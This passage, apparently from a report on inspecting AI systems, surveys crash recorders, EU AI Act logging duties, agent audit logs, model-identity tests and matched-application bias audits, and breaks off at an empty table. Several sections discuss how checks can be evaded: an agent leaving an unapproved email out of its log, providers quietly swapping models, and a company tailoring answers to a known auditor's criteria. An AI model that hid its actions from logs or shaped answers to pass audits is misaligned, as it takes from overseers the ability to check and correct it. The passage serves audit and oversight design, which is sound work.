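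The EU is extending the requirement to heavy vehicles. According to EUDARTS Group, which tracks European EDR rules, it applies to new types of truck and bus from January 2026 and to all new registrations from January 2029.

### Who was driving

Ordinary EDRs are designed for cars driven by people. Part 563 defines the brake reading by whether someone pressed the pedal, and the accelerator reading by how much acceleration the driver requested. If software is driving, the record could show a car slowing down with nobody pressing the brake pedal. The European status fields help because they show whether systems such as emergency braking and automated steering were active.

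A separate device, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), records whether the driver or the automated system was in control. It makes a time-stamped entry when the system is switched on or off, when it asks the driver to take over and when the driver overrides it. Suppose the entries show that the system was engaged at 14:02, asked the driver to take over at 14:31:47 and gave up control at 14:31:55, three seconds before a crash. Investigators then know that a person was in control at impact but had been driving for only three seconds.

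A DSSAD records every handover, whether or not the vehicle crashes, so an officer at a routine stop could in principle learn something from it if the law allowed the officer to read it.

UN Regulation No 157, on cars that keep their lane automatically, requires a DSSAD, and the EU's 2019 regulation calls for "event data recorders for automated vehicles". China published a mandatory national standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, in August 2024, with effect from 1 January 2026. An earlier Chinese standard, GB 39732-2020, covers ordinary EDRs and requires them to record at least 5 seconds of data at two samples a second.

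The United States has no such requirement. A vehicle technology group within the IEEE, an engineering association, urged NHTSA to adopt the group's DSSAD standard, which it called a "Scientific Witness". NHTSA declined in the May 2026 rule because the proposed rule had dealt only with the timing of EDR recordings. The agency was taking part in UN work on a global regulation for automated driving that may include a DSSAD. If the United States votes for that regulation, NHTSA must begin a rulemaking to consider it but need not adopt it.

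### Who may read the data

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, crash data in the United States belong to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Anyone else may retrieve the data only with that person's consent, under a court or administrative order, or under another of the law's exceptions. One exception allows traffic safety research, provided the researchers do not disclose who owned the car or its identification number.

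A police officer at a crash therefore can't just plug in a reader, as an officer with a control card can with a tachograph. The difference can be defended because truck drivers work under a licensing system that exists partly to check their hours, whereas most car drivers are private individuals. An employer that ranks job applicants is closer to a haulier than to a private motorist, so a law could reasonably require it to open its records to a labour inspector without a court order, although the applicants' details would still need protection.

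The EU also limits national authorities' use of EDR data to accident research and analysis, which includes the approval of vehicle systems. The regulation does not mention prosecution. The recorder also may not store the date, time, location, or enough of the vehicle identification number to identify the individual car. This protects drivers from routine surveillance, but anyone who downloads the data from a wreck already knows whose car it is.

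Owning the data does not help much if someone else can get to them first. The IEEE group warned NHTSA that unauthorised people could copy or delete crash data through the diagnostic port, and proposed locking the port with encrypted keys. Disputes over data held by Cruise and Tesla have shown that the fullest records from automated cars may be on the manufacturer's servers, and a law about the recorder in the car may not cover those records.

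### What a crash recorder for AI would miss

An AI system that moves could use much of this design. A driverless truck can carry a crash sensor, and investigators could get basic facts without the provider's help by using a reading tool sold to the public. A handover log would show whether a person or the software was in control.

None of this would explain why the software acted as it did. When a human driver fails to brake, the EDR records the failure and the police can ask the driver why. They can't question software in the same way, and the speed and brake readings don't show whether it failed to detect a pedestrian or detected her and predicted that she would stop. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, camera footage from inside and outside the car was essential to reconstructing the crash, but the American and UN definitions of an EDR both exclude video. Even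 with footage, investigators would need the system's internal records to learn how it interpreted the scene.

The program that ranks job applicants has a more basic problem, which is that nothing would trigger the recorder. An unfair rejection produces a score and an email, just as a fair one does, and the applicant may never find out that anything went wrong.

A complaint could be the trigger, but it would often come too late. Suppose the program keeps 30 days of records and preserves them whenever someone complains. An applicant rejected on 1 March learns in May that the employer hired someone less qualified, and complains on 10 May. The recorder saves everything since 10 April, but the records of the rejection are already gone.

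The program could instead monitor its own results and save its records if, for example, the share of women it shortlists suddenly drops. This would be quicker, but somebody would have to decide how large a drop should trigger a save, and the program would need data on each applicant's sex. At a small employer, it might take a year of applications to distinguish bias from chance. The check would also miss a program that had been biased from its first day, because the share would not drop.

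It is also unclear how far back the recording should go. NHTSA could choose 20 seconds because researchers had measured how long drivers' manoeuvres last. A biased ranking may result from data the provider used to train the model a year before the applicant applied, and no recorder at the employer's office would capture that.

The handover log is more promising. An employer accused of leaving hiring decisions to software may answer that a manager makes every decision and the program only advises. An inspector could check this answer against a time-stamped record of the manager's reviews, especially if it also showed how often the manager departed from the program's ranking. But the inspector would need entries for every application, including the hundreds that drew no complaint, so the program would have to log its work continuously.

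## Logs for AI systems: laws, standards and proposals

In 2017, several years before the EU wrote logging into its AI law, Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Lab and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford argued that robots and other autonomous systems should carry a recorder that runs continuously, like an aircraft's flight data recorder. They called it an "ethical black box" because they thought it irresponsible to put robots among people without one.

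### The ethical black box

Five years later, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presented a first draft of an open standard for recorders in robots that interact with people. The recorder is software that receives data from the robot and sends nothing back, so it cannot affect what the robot does. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. Another gives the number of records in memory and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest describe the robot's operation, and when the memory is full, new ones overwrite the oldest.

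The draft suggests saving motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, and a camera image at most once every ten seconds. A user's command goes into the record when it arrives. In one sample entry, two of a small wheeled robot's eight infrared readings are well above the rest, and the decision field contains the code 0020 and the words "obstacle detected". The robot was turning left to avoid something on its right.

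A car's event data recorder has no equivalent of that decision field, which records a reason as well as a movement. But the field is optional, as is everything else in an operating record apart from housekeeping items such as the time and a checksum, so a recorder could meet the draft standard without saving a single decision. Manufacturers also choose their own decision codes, so 0020 may mean different things in different robots. The checksum reveals accidental damage, but anyone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum.

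The draft is mainly for accident investigators, though designers could use the data to find faults. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) imagine a care robot that fails to call for help and wanders aimlessly while its elderly owner lies on the floor. Without a recorder, her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why it failed. Winfield and colleagues want such investigations to work as they do in aviation, where investigators aim to learn from accidents and keep their evidence separate from attempts to punish anyone.

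A field official's job, by contrast, is to find violations. A company has less reason to keep an honest record of its robot's mistakes if the record can lead to a fine. Tachograph law deals with this conflict through seals, signatures and independent certification. The 2022 draft specifies none of these.

### The duty to log under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires logs from systems it classes as "high-risk" because of their possible effects on health, safety or fundamental rights. These include programs that filter job applications or evaluate candidates (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, the recorded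 events should help to reveal risks and substantial modifications, let the provider monitor the product after sale, and let the deployer monitor it in use.

For most systems, Article 12 lists no specific items that the log must contain. Zhao (2026) objects in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article requires recording but does not establish which records would settle a particular question about the system, or who would have to write them.

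The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Logs for these systems must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An officer could check these items one by one. The Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, so an entry with one name would be a good reason to ask questions. The required items do not include the verifiers' decisions, so an officer with only those items could see that a system produced 12 matches in an afternoon, but not how many were wrong.

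Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would be long enough to preserve the records of the applicant who was rejected on 1 March and complained on 10 May, which a 30-day memory would have lost, but not long enough to help someone who found out in October.

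The phrase "under their control" may limit field inspection more than the six-month retention period does. A tachograph stores its records in the truck, but the hiring program runs on the provider's servers, so the employer may control only the logs it can download. A labour inspector would then have to formally request any others from the provider, possibly in another country. The Act requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs, but an employer can follow those instructions only if the provider has built an export function.

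These duties do not apply yet. Those for hiring programs were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products covered by other EU safety laws. Driverless trucks are mostly outside these duties because the Act leaves motor vehicles to vehicle law. The July amendments moved machinery into the same group, so fewer of the Act's obligations will apply to robots that count as machinery.

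Systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unmodified. A labour inspector in 2028 could therefore find that an older hiring program has no usable log but violates no rule. It may also be hard to tell whether the exemption still applies, because one purpose of the logs is to reveal substantial modifications, and exempt systems need not keep logs.

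### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to supply the details that Article 12 leaves open. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements that the standard covers. Two logging standards are in preparation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international ISO/IEC 24970 as the technical foundation and the European prEN 18229-1 as its adaptation to the AI Act.

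Neither standard was finished in September 2026, when Zhao found the international one at the final-draft stage and the European one under approval. The catalogue entries for the European editions give forecast publication dates of 14 June and 30 May 2027. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed AI standards to skip their formal vote if the public enquiry goes well, and to hold any comments over for the next version. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must then check each standard against the Act and list it in the EU's Official Journal before the presumption applies. If the standards are published on the forecast dates, the Commission will have about six months to do this before the duties begin.

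The November 2025 draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC (2025), groups the triggers for a log entry by source. Some arise in operation, such as software errors, unusual inputs and user requests. Others come from human oversight or from automated monitoring, which includes detecting unwanted bias. Companies choose which events to log based on risk and must justify their criteria in the technical documentation.

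An inspector would probably get more from the European draft of May 2026, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*. It defines traceability under Article 12 as an authority's ability to verify from the logs that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. This is close to the version check that a labour inspector could make in a minute or two. The draft also links storage time to harm, so if a possible harm is irreversible, the logs must be kept until someone can identify and attribute it. A missed job might count as irreversible, which could extend storage well beyond six months, but the provider makes the assessment.

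Neither draft requires logs to be in a format that a common tool could open. In the international draft, ISO/IEC allow log entries to be anything from structured data to screenshots, and state that a logging component "does not assume a fixed structure". They recommend a standard format for timestamps and offer a model data structure, but only in an annex that companies need not follow. VDE also note that the draft imposes no fixed schema. The European draft relies on the international one and has no clause on file formats. Each provider must document the structure of its own logs, so a specialist could write a converter for any one product, but an officer visiting ten employers with ten different hiring programs might need ten converters.

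The committees had reason to avoid a fixed format, since their standards must work for medical devices as well as hiring programs, and ISO/IEC acknowledge that developers often can't know what is important to log until a system is running. This is a good argument against one format for all AI but a much weaker one against a format for a single trade. Hiring programs have a lot in common. Punzi and colleagues outline a process in which the software extracts information from a CV, converts it into numbers, scores it against the job description and produces a shortlist, and then a person decides. A labour ministry could specify a dozen fields for that process without waiting for agreement on what a medical scanner should record.

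### What an agent's log should contain

Much of the recent work concerns AI agents, which are systems in which a model carries out a task by operating other software, for example to read files and send emails. An agent can do harm at any step of a long task, and its final output may not show which step was harmful. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and logs of the agent's inputs and outputs.

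*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from what an investigator needs. An incident may come from the system itself (for instance, its training data), from its circumstances (such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page), or from a misunderstood request. To tell these apart, investigators would need the activity log, information about the agent's tools, and access to the system and its documentation. Ojewale and colleagues (2026) add the human decisions around a system. According to Zhao, their audit trails link technical records to approvals, waivers and attestations, so a reader could find out who allowed a system into use.

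Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) propose very detailed logs for agents in a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Agent developers would capture inputs, tool calls with their details, outputs, outcomes and "reasoning traces". These traces would include the plans that the agent rejected and the influence of information it retrieved. Deployers would adapt the logging to their own use and protect it from tampering. Bengio and colleagues find that regulators are converging on automatic, tamper-evident logs from which an auditor could reconstruct a chain of decisions. This seems to overstate what Article 12 requires, since it does not mention tampering and leaves nearly all the contents of the log to the provider.

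The same report describes an OpenAI proposal for an "action ledger" that shows users what an agent did on their behalf. Such a ledger might be more practical for a field official than the full log. The deployer could open it on the spot, as a truck driver can print out the day's record.

Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, give a more exact list of fields. Both work at JFrog, a software company, and their main example is an agent that writes code. The recorder keeps a log of each session, and a signed statement connects the sessions to the result, such as a particular change to a program. They describe the design but do not report any use of it. A log must name the software that runs the agent and its version, but naming the underlying model is optional. If the log names the model, it has separate fields for the model requested and the model used. An inspector would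 want both, because a provider can send a request to a different model without the deployer noticing.

Zhao works backwards from the claim to be checked. In an invented example, a law firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. On 6 March the agent emails an attachment to a press address. The chat interface logged a user's confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that recipient and file. If the server's record is complete, this email refutes the firm's claim.

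Confirming the claim is much harder. If the agent sent two approved emails, its log would look the same whether or not it also sent a third without approval and left it out, so nobody can tell from the log alone whether the claim is true. Zhao uses this to prove that no sound method can confirm such a claim without evidence that would expose an unrecorded violation. A mail server that the agent doesn't control could supply that evidence.

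The result can be useful in short inspections. If an employer states that a manager reviews every rejection, an officer can disprove the statement in a few minutes by finding one authentic rejection that is missing from a complete record of reviews. If the officer finds no such rejection, this shows only that the log contains none.

| Proposal | System and version | Actions | Reasons | Human approval |
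|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winfield and colleagues, for robots | Robot's name; version optional | Motor positions and replies, all optional | Decision code and reason, optional | No field |
| Bengio and colleagues | Under a separate principle on identity | Tool calls with details, outputs and outcomes | Goals, rejected plans, influence of retrieved information | Not in the list for logs |
| Kainan and Hershman | Software that runs the agent; model optional | Tool calls with details and results | The model's written reasoning | Accountable owner; reviewer optional |
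| Zhao, email example | Agent's version | Tool, recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment | None | Permission that a separate server also records |

The proposals differ most over whether logs should record an agent's reasons. An investigator with weeks to work may learn a lot from an agent's rejected plans. But a model's written reasoning is itself an output, which may not describe what determined the action, and it is long. For a field official, the recipient of an email is likely to be more useful than several pages of reasoning about whether to send it. Yet, as Zhao points out, a draft internet standard for agent identity leaves out this kind of detail. Its minimum audit fields include the action requested but not its recipient, so a log could show that an agent asked to send an email without showing where it was going.

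### Logs and incident reports

A log continuously records a system's operation, most of it ordinary, while a company sends an incident report to the authorities after something has gone wrong. The AI Act covers incident reports separately, in Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. This authority is the national body that checks products after they reach the market.

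An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Such a breach could include discrimination in hiring.

The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The deadline is 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several countries. These limits normally run from the moment the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, which is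 important for software that it could otherwise replace overnight.

None of these deadlines starts until somebody notices the incident. If nobody at the provider becomes aware that a hiring program is rejecting qualified women, the 15-day period does not begin. Providers could discover some of these incidents by analysing the logs. An official who found a serious incident in a log could also ask whether the provider had reported it.

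The incident report may go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. Under the July amendments, the Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider and systems integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. According to Orrick, it also receives the incident reports for these systems. A labour inspector might therefore have to ask the Office whether an employer's system has a history of incidents.

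### A log entry for the hiring program

No standard specifies the fields for a hiring program's log, but the proposals suggest what a useful entry might contain. Below is an invented entry for the applicant who scored 41 against a cut-off of 50.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 18,204 |
| Application received | 1 March 2028, 09:14:07 |
| Vacancy | 77, warehouse supervisor |
| Applicant | A-5581 (the employer keeps the name separately) |
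| Program version | 6.2.1 |
| Model requested / used | Standard model / release of 21 February 2028 |
| CV | Fingerprint 9c41…e7 |
| Reading of the CV | Warning: no dates found for one job |
| Score / cut-off | 41 / 50 |
| Cut-off last changed | 28 February 2028, from 40 to 50, by user HR-4 |
| Program's recommendation | Reject |
| Human review | HR-2 opened the file at 11:02:10 and confirmed the rejection at 11:02:19 |
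| Email to applicant | 1 March 2028, 11:05:32 |

An officer could use this entry to establish, in ten minutes, which version of the program scored the application and compare it with the version in the provider's documentation. The model behind the program had been released only nine days before. The employer had raised the cut-off from 40 two days before the application arrived, and this applicant would have passed under the old one. The program had trouble reading the CV. A manager confirmed the rejection nine seconds after opening the file, which is barely enough time to notice the warning and not enough to read the CV.

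Most of these warrant further questions but are not violations. HR-2 may have read the CV on paper that morning, and an employer may change its cut-off for good reasons. The questions are specific, though, and the officer can put them to HR-2 and HR-4 on the same visit.

A summary of the whole log would also show the officer whether any entry numbers were missing and how long managers usually took to review a decision. If the median review of 240 rejections lasted eight seconds, for example, the employer would find it hard to argue that the program only advises. To test whether the log was complete, the officer could compare its number of applications with the count kept by the job website they came through. That count would serve some of the same purpose as the tachograph's second source of motion data. Applications and rejection emails usually leave a record outside the program, although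 scores do not.

The entry can't show whether the applicant deserved 41 or how the program treated the job with missing dates. It also omits the applicant's sex and ethnic origin, so even 10,000 such entries would not reveal a bias against women. The provider may not be able to supply the missing information either. Punzi and colleagues describe recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose model, where the seller may lack the technical information needed to demonstrate compliance.

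### Storage, trade secrets and privacy

ISO/IEC warn that logging adds complexity and can slow a system down, so they suggest logging according to risk, with more frequent entries during a cyberattack, for example. The burden depends mostly on what goes into the log. An entry like the one above takes about a kilobyte, so a million applications would fill a gigabyte, which is trivial for a company that runs AI models. A camera image in the ethical black box's sample records takes 307,200 bytes, and a robot that saved one every ten seconds around the clock would produce about 2.7 gigabytes a day. Overwriting old records keeps this manageable but erases the evidence for late complaints.

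Trade secrets are a more serious objection to the fullest logs than to short ones. A provider's instructions to its model and the model's reasoning may reveal much about how a product works. The version number, the cut-off and the time of a review reveal very little, and an officer can use them to answer most of the questions that could be settled in ten minutes. A log can also hold a fingerprint of a document instead of the document itself, as in Zhao's email example, so that an investigator can later verify a copy without the log exposing its contents. The AI Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets that they obtain in their work.

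Privacy is the hardest of the three. A complete log of a hiring program would contain the CVs and scores of people, most of whom never learn that the log exists. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's warning that logs become a target for attackers. ISO/IEC propose removing identifying details and limiting what the log collects. VDE adds that, under the draft, a third party may receive logs only if it can store them securely and delete them when it no longer needs them. Zhao advises keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs.

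None of the 25 items in the tachograph's short radio message identifies the driver. An equivalent for the hiring program could list the version, the date of the last change, any interruptions in logging, the number of rejections and how many of them had no human review. An officer could read this summary without seeing anything about an applicant, and would open individual entries only if something in the summary warranted it, or for a small random sample.

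Such a list would protect applicants' privacy but would not reveal discrimination against them, because detecting it requires data on characteristics that a log designed to protect privacy would omit. The July amendments ease this conflict slightly. According to Orrick, the amendments extend the legal basis for processing specially protected data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias, when this is strictly necessary and subject to safeguards such as pseudonyms and prompt deletion. They do not require anyone to process such data, so many employers' logs will probably contain no data in which an officer could find bias.

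## Testing an AI system from outside by asking it questions

Inspectors who write the job applications themselves know which ones carry a woman's name and can see how the system scores them, so they can look for discrimination that a privacy-protecting log would not reveal. This is probably the best argument for testing from outside. The result doesn't depend on what the owner chose to record, and inspectors don't need to know how the system works.

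### Two checks through a standard port

Car and casino inspectors already query software through a standard connection. American cars from 1996 onwards fail their emissions inspection if the diagnostic port is missing or doesn't work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emission Control System Performance Warranty Tests* (2014), an inspector plugs a test computer into the port while the engine runs. The computer first checks which self-tests the car has completed. If more than one is unfinished on a car from 2001 or later, the owner must drive it for a while and bring it back. Erasing a car's fault codes also resets its self-tests, so an owner can't pass by erasing the codes just before the inspection.

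The computer then queries the car's software about whether it has switched on the engine warning light. If it has, the computer retrieves the fault codes and the car fails. Otherwise, the car passes, even with fault codes in its memory. The inspector also looks at the dashboard, because a car fails if its software reports that the light is on but the light is dark.

A pass shows that the car's diagnostic system has finished nearly all its checks and isn't reporting a fault that should turn on the warning light. The inspector doesn't measure the exhaust, so he or she will also miss any fault that the diagnostic software fails to detect.

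California also uses the port to check which software the car is running. The car returns the manufacturer's name for its engine program and a number calculated from the program. Any modification produces a different number, according to the state Bureau of Automotive Repair's *Cal ID and CVN Detect Programming Modifications*. Since 19 July 2021, a car has failed if its software came from someone other than the manufacturer and lacks the state's approval. The inspector doesn't have to show that the modified software pollutes more (Autoblog, 2021). The owner must restore approved software for the car to pass. The Bureau sends disputed results to a referee.

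Casino inspectors make a similar check on slot machines. *Empowering Regulators with GAT* (Toms, 2023) describes the method. Toms works for Gaming Laboratories International, a company that tests gaming machines for regulators. When the company certifies a game, it runs the software through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, here called a signature. Changing any part of the file changes the signature. In the casino, the inspector connects a laptop to the slot machine by cable and has the machine calculate the signature of its own software. If the result matches the company's, the inspector can be confident that the software is what the company tested.

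The Missouri Gaming Commission (2025) requires the port used for the check to be inside the locked cabinet but outside the locked compartment that holds the processor, so the inspector never touches the parts that decide the game. The check must work without restarting the machine and take no more than 20 minutes. Missouri's method also mixes a key into the calculation of the software's signature. If the inspector supplies a new key at each visit, the machine can't pass by repeating an old answer. Altered software could still pass if it kept a copy of the original and calculated the signature from that.

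Toms answers this worry by noting that inspectors verified the signature program when the software was delivered. That is only partly reassuring, since someone who alters the game later could also alter the signature program. His better answer is that inspectors can still remove the storage device and check it on separate equipment, which is slow but doesn't rely on the machine.

A matching signature proves only that a slot machine is running the approved software, so the fairness of the game has to be checked during approval. Missouri requires slot machines to pay back at least 80 percent of wagers over ten million plays, and any advertised prize must come up, statistically, at least once in 50 million games. An inspector playing one game every five seconds would need nearly eight years to play 50 million. The laboratory can examine the program instead, and a matching signature then shows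 that its finding applies to a machine in any casino in the state.

### Identifying a model from its answers

A hiring program on a remote server could return a signature too. But the labour inspector couldn't tell whether the server had calculated it from the program that was scoring applicants, and would have no storage device to remove. Researchers have therefore tried to identify models from their answers alone.

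In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare answers from a provider with answers from a trusted copy of the model it claims to sell. They take 25 passages from Wikipedia, each cut off after 100 characters, and ask both models to continue each passage ten times. Language models choose words partly at random, so even two identical models give different continuations. The test therefore checks whether continuations from different sources differ more than continuations from the same source.

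The test compares the two sources by counting the positions at which two continuations of the same passage have the same token (a word or part of a word). Suppose two continuations from the trusted copy typically match at 12 of 50 positions, as do two from the provider, but a continuation from the trusted copy and one from the provider match at only 9. The distance between the sources is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the provider were serving the same model, continuations from different sources would also match at about 12 positions, and the distance would be close to zero. To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle all the continuations into two arbitrary groups many times and see how often the distance is at least 6.

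The test had a median power of 77.4 percent, which means that it detected a typical alteration, such as compressing the model to save money, about three times in four. It detected nearly all swaps of one model for another every time, but caught swaps between closely related Llama models only about three quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. They found that 11 of them differed from the model Meta had published. (Liang co-founded one of the companies tested, Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this.)

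Resellers may be worse. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Of 24 endpoints, the addresses at which the services offered particular models, 11 failed an identity check. On a medical exam, what the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37 percent, while Google's own service scored 84 percent. A company that builds a hiring program on resold access could itself be deceived, and might find out from an inspector's test. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model supports a finding of substitution but doesn't prove it, and that passing once doesn't show that an endpoint will pass next month.

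Honest providers also change their output, which is a bigger problem for inspectors. A provider may switch off a model's step-by-step reasoning or add standing instructions without replacing the model. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) served one model in nine legitimate configurations and tried six published identity tests on it, including Gao and colleagues'. Every test falsely accused the honest provider in at least one configuration, and three did so every time when reasoning was off. When Lu and colleagues compared their own evidence with a single default configuration, collecting four times as much evidence raised the rate of false accusations from 23.7 to 37.0 percent on average, because a larger sample makes harmless differences easier to detect.

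The proposed remedy is to make the permitted configurations part of the claim. The tester collects answers from the genuine model in each configuration and rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. For one of the models, this cut false accusations from 68.6 to 1.4 percent. A public register of approved AI systems would therefore have to list each version's permitted configurations as well as its name. A law could easily leave this requirement out, and officers would then accuse many innocent companies.

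A provider could also substitute another model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, a 2025 paper, addressed this, but its method had no power to detect a 10 percent substitution when TokenRhythm Technologies (2026), in *API-TAIL*, compared several tests with the same allowance for honest variation. The company's own method measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers together, and counts those that still stand out. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent substitution in 13 of the 16 settings tested. But it never detected a 10 percent substitution when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, from the developer's own platform with default settings.

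For systems that act through other software, *AgentProv* (2026) identifies the underlying model from the tools the system chooses when several would do the job. It distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested, but it was one of the six methods that wrongly flagged honest providers in Lu and colleagues' trials.

An inspectorate may need to know only whether the model behind a service has changed since approval, not which model it is. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its first token. They found likely changes, including nine across 14 endpoints run by one provider, Fireworks. Checking one endpoint hourly would cost about 14 cents a year, but fewer than a quarter of endpoints on a large marketplace return these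 probabilities.

A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the model's answers. It uses inputs for which the model gives two tokens almost exactly equal probability. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same answer every time, but on these inputs it switches between the two tokens. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the switching stops. Finding such inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services. An inspectorate could find them on the day a system is approved and resend them later from its own office, so that officers would know about a change before they visited. The method doesn't show whether a change was harmful or even deliberate.

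Most of these tests require text output, but the hiring program returns a score. A cruder check might be enough, in which the authority runs 50 invented CVs through the program when approving it and keeps the scores, and an officer submits the same CVs during a visit. If the program always gives the same CV the same score, a single difference shows that something has changed. If its scores vary a little by chance, the officer would have to submit each CV several times and compare averages.

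### Matched applications

An approved version of an AI system can still discriminate. Economists have long tested employers for discrimination by sending pairs of invented applications that differ in one trait. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the design to a 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered real job advertisements under distinctively White or Black names and compared how often employers called back.

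The effects can be small. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 applications, in which distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. If about a quarter of applicants normally hear back, an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size requires roughly 13,000 applications, which is more than a labour inspector could send to one warehouse.

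Software makes this much easier. A recruiter will notice the same CV arriving twice under different names, but a program that scores each application separately won't, so the tester can change only the name and run hundreds of pairs in an afternoon. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applies the design to language models. For each real job posting in a set, it generates four pairs of candidates, matched on education, work history, age and gender but given different names.

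Suppose an inspector submits 200 pairs, each with one man and one woman. In 170 pairs the program treats both the same, so those pairs don't show which sex it favors. In the other 30, it shortlists only the man 22 times and only the woman 8 times. If the program favored neither sex, each of those 30 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6 percent of the time. The inspector therefore has good evidence that the program favors men. It shortlisted 14 more men than women across the 200 pairs, which gives an estimated gap of 7 percentage points.

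A program that reacts to a name isn't necessarily reacting to ethnic origin, because a name can also suggest a person's education, income or citizenship. Testing with matched pairs also misses a common kind of discrimination. If the program marks down gaps in employment, it will reject more women, because women take more time off to care for children. But both members of a matched pair have the same gap, so the program treats them alike and passes the test.

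Since 1 April 2018, labour inspectors in Belgium have been able to test employers with anonymous "mystery calls" under strict conditions, according to Eubelius' *Social inspection goes "undercover"* (2018). The law concerns hiring in general, but an invented applicant can expose a discriminatory rejection whether a manager or a program made it. It also tests the system as the employer set it up, including the chosen cut-off, which a test of the provider's software alone would leave out.

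The early results were poor. The Brussels Times' *'Mystery calls' unable to fight employment discrimination in Belgium* reported that inspectors had proposed four possible cases, of which only two were approved, and neither led to a recorded offence. This was partly because inspectors could act only on strong indications of discrimination, based on complaints. Most rejected applicants don't know why they were rejected, so this requirement prevents testing in the cases where it would be most useful. In January 2022 the government introduced a bill to remove obstacles to the tests (Belgian Chamber of Representatives, 2022), and the Chamber passed it that March. The law firm Claeys & Engels' *Proactive detection of discrimination on the labour market through mystery calls* describes this as lowering the threshold. In March 2026 the Flemish government announced its own plan to send employers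 fake applications, focusing on age and migration, according to Gilbert's (2026) *Flanders announces "mystery calls" initiative to uncloak hiring bias*.

### Questions with known answers

Officials can also ask questions to which they already know the acceptable answers. For the hiring program, they might submit CVs that plainly meet every requirement in the job description, which the program should never reject. This test is suitable for an officer who isn't a specialist because it avoids cases where reasonable recruiters might disagree.

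The questions can be a fixed set or a new random sample each time. A fixed set lets an authority compare providers, and compare this year's version of a system with last year's, but it has to stay secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a company that knows what an auditor will accept can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. A random sample is harder to prepare for, and it also lets the inspector estimate how often the system fails.

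Suppose the inspector submits 300 random CVs and the program handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 1 percent, so the inspector can report, with 95 percent confidence, that the program fails on no more than about 1 percent of applications. When there are no failures, dividing 3 by the number of CVs gives approximately this limit. If the program had mishandled one of the 300, the limit would be about 1.6 percent.

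A limit of 1 percent still leaves room for a lot of harm. If the program handles a million applications a year, a fault that affects one in 10,000 would harm 100 people a year, yet only about 3 percent of such tests would reveal it.

| Random questions, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
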